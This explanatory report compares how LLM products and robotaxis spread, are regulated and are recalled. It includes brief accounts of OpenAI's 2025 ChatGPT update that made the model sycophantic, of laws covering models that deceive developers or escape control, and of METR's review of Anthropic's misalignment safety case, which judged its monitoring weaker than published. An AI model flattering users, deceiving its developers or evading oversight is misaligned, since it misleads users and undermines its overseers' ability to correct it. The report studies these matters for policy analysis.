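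Tests inside a workplace also suggest that models can save employees a lot of time but not replace them, because the models do much of the work but can't be left to finish it. The research group Epoch AI had models attempt tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

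### Self-selection, novelty and newer models

People choose whether to use AI and whether to answer questions about it, and this can bias the evidence in either direction. METR's second trial lost the most enthusiastic AI users, which probably made AI look less useful than it was. The same problem had begun in the first trial, where one participant described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*). OpenAI's study has the opposite problem, because all the scientists who answered its survey had signed up for a ChatGPT plan. Of those scientists, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

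Humlum and Vestergaard dealt with self-selection better than most. They checked that users and non-users had followed similar trends before ChatGPT, and their result held when they repeated the analysis using only the differences in use that came from employers' policies.

Novelty is harder to correct for. People with a new tool may use it for everything because it is fun, and then stop. They may also be slow with it for months and improve later, as the first developers to use Cursor might have. A trial of a few weeks can't distinguish these effects. Longer studies can, but the tool has changed by the time they finish.

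None of the trials or pay records covers the models now on sale. The support staff used an assistant dating from about 2020, the Danish records stop in December 2024, and METR's second trial began in August 2025, before the Remote Labor Index existed. The best score on that index then rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. People also work with AI differently now. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work for days and direct more than a thousand subordinate agents. METR already had trouble timing developers who worked on something else while an agent ran, and it isn't clear what "hours per task" would mean for someone supervising a thousand agents.

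The same METR participant thought in 2025 that it would be a mistake to still cite the 19% slowdown three months later. That was good advice about the figure itself, but the developers' misjudgement of their own speed is less likely to go out of date, because a better model doesn't make people better at timing themselves. A better model also doesn't shorten a laboratory's queue for the microscope or bring forward the annual pay talks.

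## What rollout records and past forecasts show about the pace of deployment

People have kept signing up for LLM products even though returns for employers have been slow. Published counts for LLM products and self-driving cars now cover several years and show when each one spread and when it stalled.

### Two timelines

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and started charging riders at the end of 2018. The following May, a regular customer in the Phoenix suburbs told Fortune (2019) that there had always been someone in the driver's seat. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020, eleven years after the project began.

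The service stayed small for nearly three more years. Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in early 2023, according to Human Progress. *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024) reports more than 100,000 a week by August 2024. The yearly total rose from under 1 million rides in 2023 to 4 million in 2024, according to Contrary Research, and reached 15 million in 2025. Waymo served three cities in early 2025, ten by March 2026 and 14 from September, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), though Reuters and Stumpf count 15 cities.

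OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It had a million users in five days and 100 million weekly users within a year (문, 2026, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*). By late September 2026, OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*). The table pairs figures the two companies gave at about the same time.

| Period | Waymo paid rides a week | ChatGPT weekly users | Users per ride |
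|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 200 million | 2,000 |
| March and April 2025 | 250,000 | 500 million | 2,000 |
| October to December 2025 | 450,000 | 800 million | 1,800 |
| February and March 2026 | 500,000 | 900 million | 1,800 |
| September to November 2026 | more than 500,000 | 1.2 billion | at most 2,400 |

The ratio barely moved until early 2026, so the two products had been growing at about the same rate, roughly fivefold in a year and a half. Growing fivefold is much easier from 100,000 rides than from 200 million people. Still, ChatGPT's lead in growth came mostly from its first year, when it went from zero to 100 million weekly users. Those people already had phones and internet connections, and OpenAI didn't have to open depots near them.

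Other free apps have spread almost as fast. The News in Data counts about 44 months from launch to a billion users for ChatGPT, 49 for TikTok, 92 for Instagram and 103 for Facebook. ChatGPT's count is stricter, because OpenAI reports weekly users and the others report monthly ones. By Meta's own count, Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, because Meta put it inside WhatsApp and Instagram. These figures support the deployment economics explanation, but they also suggest that much of ChatGPT's speed comes from being a free app at a time when smartphones are widespread.

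Growth slowed for both products in 2026. Waymo's rides in California reached 330,400 a week in April, fell to about 288,000 in July and August, and recovered to about 357,000 in September, by Hubbard's calculation. OpenAI had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and reached that number about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The jump to 1.2 billion soon afterwards may partly reflect a wider count, since OpenAI called it "our collective 1.2B weekly users."

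### A fairer measure than rides or users

ChatGPT use can't be converted into taxi rides at a fixed rate. A weekly user may have asked only one free question that week, while a driverless ride takes up a car for perhaps 15 minutes, costs the passenger nearly $20 and does a job that would otherwise need a driver. Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) reports that users sent more than 3 billion messages a day in August 2025, or about 30 a week for each weekly user.

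A fairer comparison is the share of the relevant activity that each product handles. Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026. Uber and Lyft together provide roughly 25 to 27 million a month there, according to Donnelly's *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California*, which relies on figures from the state's regulator. Waymo's share of the three companies' trips is therefore between 5% and 6%.

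For language models, the nearest equivalent is the share of working hours in which people use them. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming track this with a quarterly survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. People used generative AI, the category that includes LLM products, in 6.3% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

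The two shares are surprisingly close, but comparing them overstates Waymo's progress relative to generative AI's. Waymo's share covers only taxi rides, a small part of driving, in California, its largest market. The 6.3% covers all paid work in the country, including truck driving and nursing. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and in February Waymo's cars were covering about 4 million miles a week, or roughly one in every 16,000 miles driven. Generative AI's 6.3% is about a thousand times that share.

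A robotaxi replaces the driver, while a chatbot usually only helps the worker. Workers in the survey estimated that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours. If we count only those saved hours as work that AI took over, chatbots' lead over robotaxis falls to about 350 times. People are bad at estimating such savings, as METR's programmers showed, but the gap is too wide for any plausible correction to close.

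### Having tried AI and relying on it

Adoption figures for AI range from about 2% to about 70%, depending on the question asked. The figures in the table below all come from the survey by Bick and his colleagues, but they cover slightly different months. The first two rows are from Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), and the rest are from the FRED Blog.

| Measure, United States | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
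|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours with AI assistance | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Six in ten adults use AI, but only one in sixteen hours of American work involves it. Dividing the share of work hours that involve AI by the share of people who used it at work in the past week gives a rough estimate of how much of their work time those users spend with it. That estimate rose from 14.5% to 16.1%. About three quarters of the growth in AI-assisted hours therefore came from more people using AI, and only about a quarter from heavier use per person, even though the models improved greatly over the same period.

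*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that early in the rollout, in late 2024, only 10% of workers used generative AI every workday and another 17% used it on some days.

AI use is also spread thinly across tasks. Bick and his colleagues asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their main job tasks AI regularly helped them complete. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But among workers who did a given task, the share using AI for it exceeded half in fewer than 3% of tasks and did not exceed 70% in any.

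Surveys of companies give lower figures. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, so the jump to about 17% that November doesn't show sudden growth. The share has since grown to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

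Later that month the Bureau changed the question again, to ask about "Super Intelligence", the term a presidential order now requires for AI. The share dipped to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, so the new wording seems to have had little effect on the results.

The share of firms using AI is much lower than the share of workers using it, partly because most firms are very small. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that about 41% of firms with at least 250 staff were using AI by early October, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. Weighting firms by employment raises the overall share from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering the previous winter. Some workers also use AI at firms that haven't formally adopted it.

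*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in four countries actively use AI. More than two thirds of the nearly 6,000 executives surveyed used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A forecast of AI's effect on the economy should give more weight to the hours of use than to the share of firms using it.

### What limited growth at each stage

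Economics can't explain why self-driving cars were slow to reach users before 2020, because the software still needed a person behind the wheel. Karpathy called the work of reducing its error rate to an acceptable level the "march of nines."

OpenAI also worked for seven years before it launched ChatGPT, while Google's self-driving project took eleven years to offer driverless rides to the public. The four-year difference is modest, and language model research began well before OpenAI was founded.

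A much larger difference appeared after the launches. About 46 months after each product opened to the public, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and Waymo was giving 100,000 rides a week. Long research explains why robotaxis started late, but most of the present gap in scale opened up once both products worked. Deployment economics could explain much of that gap, though driving software doesn't start working everywhere at once. Waymo's first service covered wide suburban roads in Arizona, and dense cities took longer.

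Permits were the next obstacle in California. In August 2023, the state's regulator allowed Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco. Monthly paid trips in the state rose from 12,617 in August to 72,595 in December, according to Visual Capitalist's *Visualizing Waymo’s Rise In Ridership*. Software doesn't improve sixfold in four months, so most of the increase must have come from the permit. Some of it was only a change in billing, because Waymo had been giving driverless rides in the city for free.

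But a permit did not produce sustained growth. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that passenger travel stayed below half a million miles a month until mid-2024, then climbed to nearly five million by September 2025. The climb began around when Waymo dropped its San Francisco waiting list. Since then, growth has probably depended mostly on the number of vehicles. Each car has given a steady 18 or 19 rides a day, so ridership has grown only about as fast as the fleet.

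In 2026, the area where Waymo had permission to operate in California grew faster than its service. Hubbard reports that the area covered by the company's California filing more than tripled between the second and third quarters, from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298, while rides fell by 3%. The approval came only in mid-August, and Waymo still has to prepare the new areas before it can carry passengers there. Reliability also became a constraint again when the company suspended freeway driving. The rise in empty miles suggests that demand could become the next constraint, at least in the older markets.

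The first constraint on LLM products was a shortage of computing power. In November 2023, OpenAI stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers for about a month because it couldn't serve them all. Three years later, Anthropic was paying extra for $5.0 billion of short-term capacity. Such shortages slow growth or make it expensive, but they have been much shorter than the years it takes to deploy robotaxis across a country.

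The cost of serving free users is a related problem. ChatGPT's advertising reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in under 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. That is less than a dollar a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT without paying for a subscription.

Trust now seems to be a bigger obstacle to using AI at work than access. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants work mostly with documents, which language models handle well. Researchers who ranked jobs by their suitability for AI predicted that 61% of these workers would use it, but only 16.8% do. Bick and his colleagues point to the sensitive records in such jobs, and to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in tasks such as prescribing treatment. More workers in other jobs have found uses for AI than expected, including nearly half of those in laundry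 and dry-cleaning.

Reorganisation is also slow. Of the firms that used AI last winter, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. Bick and his colleagues take this as evidence that people need time to learn where it helps, though keen users are also likely to have started earlier. If they are right, workers will use AI for more of their tasks over the next few years even if the models stop improving.

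### Driver assistance as a test case

Robotaxis differ from chatbots in that they are physical and run with nobody checking them. Supervised driver assistance is also physical, but a human driver checks it, so its history can help separate the effects of these two differences on the pace of deployment.

Tesla began sending a test version of the system it calls Full Self-Driving to a few customers in October 2020, the same month that Waymo opened driverless rides to the public. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. By early 2023, about 400,000 owners in the United States and Canada had it. Waymo was then giving about 10,000 rides a week, roughly as many as 80 of its cars provide today.

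So a product that drives a car can spread roughly as fast as other software. Tesla sent its driving software over the internet to cars it had already sold. The owners had paid for the vehicle, the cameras and the computer, and many had also paid thousands of dollars for the software. Tesla didn't need depots, cleaners or a city-by-city launch. The owners also supervised the driving without pay, and the driver remained legally responsible for the car.

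Two advantages are mixed together here, the existing hardware and the human checker. Tesla's robotaxi service had the hardware but tried to do without the checker. Tesla had millions of cars on the road and a factory that could build more, but in early 2026 its Bay Area service had about 170 cars, every one with a person on board, so a large supply of cheap cars was evidently not enough to build a large driverless fleet. Waymo had to buy expensive cars, but its software was good enough to drive without a person on board, and its fleet reached 4,000.

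This comparison suggests that the need to remove the supervisor slowed deployment more than the need for physical hardware did. But the comparison is confounded by a difference in equipment. Tesla's cars lack lidar, and Waymo would say that this cheap hardware is why they still need a person. If so, Tesla's rapid rollout depended on equipment that is good enough only under supervision.

Supervision also has drawbacks. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million US cars because regulators found that Autopilot, its simpler system, might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update, which again shows how cheaply it could reach those cars. A supervised system is also less useful to its owner than a taxi is to a passenger, because the owner has to watch the road and can't safely do other things, such as answer email.

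Most present use of LLM products resembles Tesla's system more than Waymo's. Someone asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, while Codex, the company's coding agent, had just over 2 million, many of whom presumably reviewed the code. Codex use had grown fivefold, and agents have improved a great deal since. But the billion people using chatbots are weak evidence about how quickly companies will let agents work unattended, just as 400,000 Teslas in 2023 were weak evidence that driverless Teslas were close.

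### What became of the self-driving forecasts

In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 Pacifica minivans for its driverless service. More than eight years later, Waymo's entire fleet is about 6% of that size. Waymo had not committed to buying all 62,000, but a company that expects to need a few thousand vehicles doesn't usually discuss buying that many.

Waymo had announced a similar plan two months earlier for up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day. That implies 50 trips per car per day, nearly three times Waymo's current rate, so the company overestimated both how many trips each car would make and how soon it would need so many cars.

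In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla had none in 2020 and began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car. Musk's forecast relied on software being cheap to copy. Customers already owned the cars, so Tesla would only have to send them better software. He was right that an update could reach hundreds of thousands of cars within a few years, but he misjudged when the software would be safe without a driver, and cheap copying didn't make that happen sooner.

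In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) recalls being excited by the minivan announcement because he believed that self-driving cars were on the verge of large-scale commercialisation. In January 2025, the AI industry felt to him a lot like the self-driving industry had in 2018.

The comparison with self-driving cars has considerable merit. Both industries had striking demonstrations, large investments and executives who benefited from optimistic forecasts. The most valuable version of each product has to work without supervision, where rare errors matter most. The agent that completes 41% of freelance projects today could still be years away from working without someone checking which projects it failed.

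But Waymo had no paid public service in early 2018, while LLM products already had hundreds of millions of users when Lee wrote. LLM products also earn money long before they are reliable enough to run alone, whereas Waymo could do so only by paying a safety driver. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in one quarter comes from models whose work customers mostly still check. An LLM developer can therefore use income from less reliable models to pay for making them more reliable, and its users find the faults.

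Events since January 2025 also count against the comparison with self-driving. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, whereas outsiders had trouble seeing Waymo's progress for several years after 2018. Anyone who used self-driving as a guide and forecast a long plateau in AI has so far been wrong about capability, although the slow growth in assisted work hours fits the analogy better.

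The self-driving record doesn't justify committed pessimism either. Waymo's weekly rides grew twentyfold in the two years to early 2025, even though Cruise stopped its service in late 2023. It would have been a mistake to conclude from Cruise's shutdown that robotaxis had failed. People nearly made a similar mistake about AI. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo that appeared to show large companies cutting back on AI. Under the Census Bureau's broader question, about 30% of large companies reported using AI by the following February, and about 41% by October.

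Forecasts by the buyers of AI have been much more accurate than those by its sellers. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months, and about that share were using it at the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Later, more than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 21.7% were using it in late June.

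Six months ahead is easy to forecast, and a firm knows its own plans, but the contrast still suggests a way to sort forecasts. OpenAI missed its target of a billion users by just seven months because its product already worked and the only uncertainty was how many people would use it. Musk missed by at least five years because he had to guess when a system would be reliable enough to run unsupervised, and nobody had a good way to measure how far it was from that point. A forecast that more people will use chatbots is like OpenAI's, while a date for agents to replace whole departments is like Musk's. Agents could still replace them sooner than forecast, since AI has improved faster than driving software did, but any such date needs a much wider margin of error.

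### Waymo's plan for 2027

Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the current 125 rides per car per week, 20,000 cars would give 2.5 million rides a week, five times as many as now. That growth would take about 14 months, which is faster than either Waymo or ChatGPT grew in the period covered by the first table.

Waymo added about 1,000 cars between February and October, or roughly 30 a week. To reach 8,000 by New Year, it would have needed to add about 400 a week from the day the plan became public. Sacra still put the fleet at about 4,000 on November 4, so this year's target will probably slip. Adding the other 12,000 during 2027 would take about 230 cars a week, which a car factory can easily build. According to Stumpf, Hyundai has said it plans to make "tens of thousands" of robotaxis for Waymo, but it hasn't committed to making them all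 by the end of 2027, and its announcement is a little like the earlier one about minivans.

Waymo may find it harder to attract riders than to add cars. California provides at most about 71% of its rides now. If that share held, Waymo would need nearly 1.8 million rides a week there, about 30% of what Uber and Lyft currently provide in the state. It would have to take a large part of their business, lower its fares enough to attract new riders, or depend much more on cities where it has only just opened. Tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before the launch, which is encouraging but weak evidence of demand, because signing up is free.

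Rides per car therefore matter as well as the number of cars, and 8,000 busy cars would be better evidence for the business than 20,000 underused ones. If Waymo has 20,000 cars at the end of 2027 and each still gives about 18 rides a day, buying vehicles will look like much less of an obstacle than Patel and Karpathy supposed. If each gives only nine, ridership would still reach about 1.3 million a week, but by the earlier estimate Waymo would lose money on each car.

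## What laws, permits and incident reports show about safety oversight

Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars depends on regulators, who decide where the cars may drive. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. No American regulator has similar control over language models, so a developer can release a new one to a billion people without a regulator's permission.

### Getting a robotaxi onto the road

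In California, a robotaxi company needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run its cars without a driver, and then from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers.

California's DMV tightened its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. According to the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without a driver, before it applies to open a service. It must drive at least 50,000 miles in each phase and submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

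The test miles alone don't show much about safety. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so an average driver has an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. Approval therefore depends heavily on the safety case the company writes. California DMV's rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, let the department consult outside experts and demand more data, but don't require it to test the cars.

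A permit covers only the service the company described in its application. The company must apply again before it adds an area, type of road or vehicle model, changes its hours, or raises the cars' top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Each new application requires another 25,000 test miles and a fee of $3,275. Ordinary software updates are not among these changes, so Waymo can use them to change how its cars drive without applying again.

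Waymo received its final approval for San Diego in August 2026 (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*) and opened there the next month.

After that, the company must send the DMV crash reports and quarterly counts of miles driven and cars that got stuck. Each car must keep a recording of the 30 seconds before any collision. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as dangerous. The rule sets no fine for the notice, but it gives the DMV evidence from someone other than the company. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the DMV can also demand information about risky driving. The public sees less than the regulators do. For example, Hubbard points out that the commission's published data don't show how many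 trips Waymo makes in each neighbourhood.

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, not how well the vehicle drives. NHTSA relies on crash reports and recalls. Robotaxi companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. They report most lesser crashes monthly. A company that identifies a safety defect has five working days to notify NHTSA. Robotaxi companies usually carry out a recall by installing new software, so the cars may never leave service.

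California is unusually strict. Arizona lets a company start driverless service after certifying that its cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. Texas had no driverless permit until 2026, and its new authorisation relies largely on the company's own statements. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a national system. The government will authorise vehicles, license the companies that operate them without a driver, and expect the vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. That is a higher standard than the one in Waymo's crash comparison, which uses the average driver. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

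### Releasing a language model

A model's developer makes most of these decisions itself. Its staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and may invite outsiders to test it too. The staff compare the results with the developer's own safety framework, publish a summary and release the model, which can reach every customer that day.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made parts of this process compulsory. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, meaning one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger.

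The law defines such incidents narrowly. They include catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They also include injuries from models that are stolen or escape their developer's control, and some cases of models deceiving their developers. A chatbot's harmful replies to one suicidal teenager would generally not count, whereas a robotaxi company must report a crash that sends one person to hospital. A separate California law, SB 243, requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to file yearly reports from July 2027.

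Other states are adding rules. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

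The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. California can't order this under SB 53. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them.

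For now, the US government relies on companies' promises. Six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

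| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protections | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Documentation; for the most powerful models, risk assessments and incident reports | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Risk controls, human oversight and an assessment before sale | Usually the provider's own assessment |
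| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's, with yearly audits from 2028 | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | No |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval of advanced models | Yes |

### Who can stop the service, and who pays

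The next table compares the two products in California, where the rules for both are among the strictest in the country.

| | Robotaxi | LLM product |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Two state agencies | None |
| Deadline for reports | Five days for a serious crash | 15 days after discovering a critical incident; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Independent data | Police notices, crash records and mileage that outsiders can analyse | Outside tests of released models; internal records only if the developer agrees |
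| Power to stop the service | The DMV can restrict or suspend a permit immediately | SB 53 provides for fines, not suspension |
| Liability and insurance | $5 million in cover or equivalent funds; lawsuits | Lawsuits; SB 53 requires no insurance |

If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can immediately limit a company's fleet size, roads or hours, or require a human in the car. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction applies in the meantime. Misrepresenting safety information is also grounds for immediate suspension. The DMV cited this ground when it suspended Cruise under an earlier version of the rules.

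Liability is also clearer for robotaxis because the cars record the moments before a crash. Someone harmed by a chatbot usually has to show what it wrote, that this caused the harm, and that the company was at fault, and courts have settled very little of this. Insurers also treat the two differently. Pony.ai's premiums have fallen as its cars have built up a driving record, while Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

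This may change first in Europe. A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product, so victims won't have to prove that its maker was negligent. Member states must apply it from December 9, 2026. In the United States, a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, according to Transformer.

### How quickly a rare fault reaches people

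Suppose a robotaxi service and an LLM product each have a fault that seriously harms someone once in 10 million uses. At 500,000 rides a week, the robotaxi service would cause that harm about once every 20 weeks. At 10 billion uses a week, the LLM product would cause it 1,000 times a week. The 10 billion figure is realistic, since ChatGPT's users were sending about twice as many messages a week in August 2025.

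Engineers usually need several reports before they recognise a fault. The total number of people harmed is then about

n / r + λT

where n is the number of reports they need, r the share of harms that someone reports, λ the number of harms per week and T the number of weeks it takes to withdraw the product.

If people report every harm and engineers need five reports to recognise the fault, the robotaxi company takes about 100 weeks to recognise it and the LLM provider about 50 minutes. If engineers then take three days to withdraw the product, the robotaxi will have harmed about five people by then and the LLM product about 434.

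The first term, n / r, is the same for both products, which supports releasing software widely. When software is widely used, people recognise the fault after the same five harms but almost two years sooner, and the provider can then fix it for everyone. A small fleet could have the same fault for years without anyone recognising it, and the company might expand in the meantime.

But the second term is about 429 for the LLM product and close to zero for the robotaxi. Scale is dangerous mainly because people keep being harmed while the company responds.

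Underreporting makes this worse. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, but someone who gets bad medical advice may never connect it with their illness. If people report only one in 100 of the LLM product's harms, engineers need half a week to get five reports, and the total number of harms rises to about 930. Reporting rules can reduce the harms that occur before engineers have those reports, and the power to stop a service quickly can reduce the harms that occur afterward.

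Cheap deployment removes a delay that used to provide some protection. Waymo took almost four years after its public launch to reach 100,000 rides a week, so engineers could find many faults while few people were exposed to them. An LLM provider can move all its users to a new model in a day. A shortage of cars limits exposure without legislation, although the limit weakens as the fleet grows. If 20,000 cars gave 2.5 million rides a week, the harm in the example would occur every four weeks.

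### Rollbacks, recalls and pauses

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later, according to its account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and the withdrawal took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If a quarter of them used it during those days, the update reached about 125 million people, though no one knows how many it harmed.

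Waymo took longer to fix a fault that affected far fewer people. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo told the district it was changing the software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while its buses were running, but Waymo declined, and the district had no power to force it to stop. Waymo reported no injuries.

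Austin's count came from cameras on the buses, so people outside Waymo could also check whether the company's fix had worked. ChatGPT users posted examples of its flattery, but only OpenAI could see how common it was.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following May, some of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars after at least 13 such incidents (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026).

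Despite the corrections, three Waymos entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame in November, and another appeared to try to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV declared an imminent hazard and banned driverless freeway trips, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. A Waymo spokesperson pointed out in Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The department therefore acted on near misses, without waiting for a construction worker to be hit.

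The order banned Waymo from freeways only in California, but the company stopped freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 20 it announced two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

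OpenAI could respond faster partly because it could return to an earlier version of its model. Waymo probably had no earlier software that handled closed freeway lanes properly, so it had to stay off freeways while engineers worked on the problem.

A partial ban costs a company much less than losing its permit. Waymo averaged 42,000 fewer California rides a week in July and August than at its April peak. Even if the first freeway pause caused that entire drop, the pause cost Waymo about $8 million in fares over ten weeks at Obi's average price. Alphabet's Other Bets division loses that much in about nine hours. Because a targeted restriction does so little financial damage, regulators can use one early.

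None of these remedies works for open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Once people have downloaded the model file, the developer can't delete their copies or force them to install a correction. It can publish a safer version, but someone who wants the dangerous one can keep using it, so T in the formula above has no upper limit.

### Checking a developer's safety claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised much like a robotaxi company's safety case. In the section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, Anthropic argues for a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that harm from known misalignment is likely to be low.

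In October, METR reviewed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

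Their agreement with Anthropic is therefore only moderately reassuring. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it may not stay low, since developers are working hard to remove those limits.

The review was also a modest check, and METR called its own effort "relatively lightweight." METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. By contrast, the insurance institute that studied Waymo's crashes could repeat much of the company's analysis using public records, and Waymo could not have stopped it from publishing.

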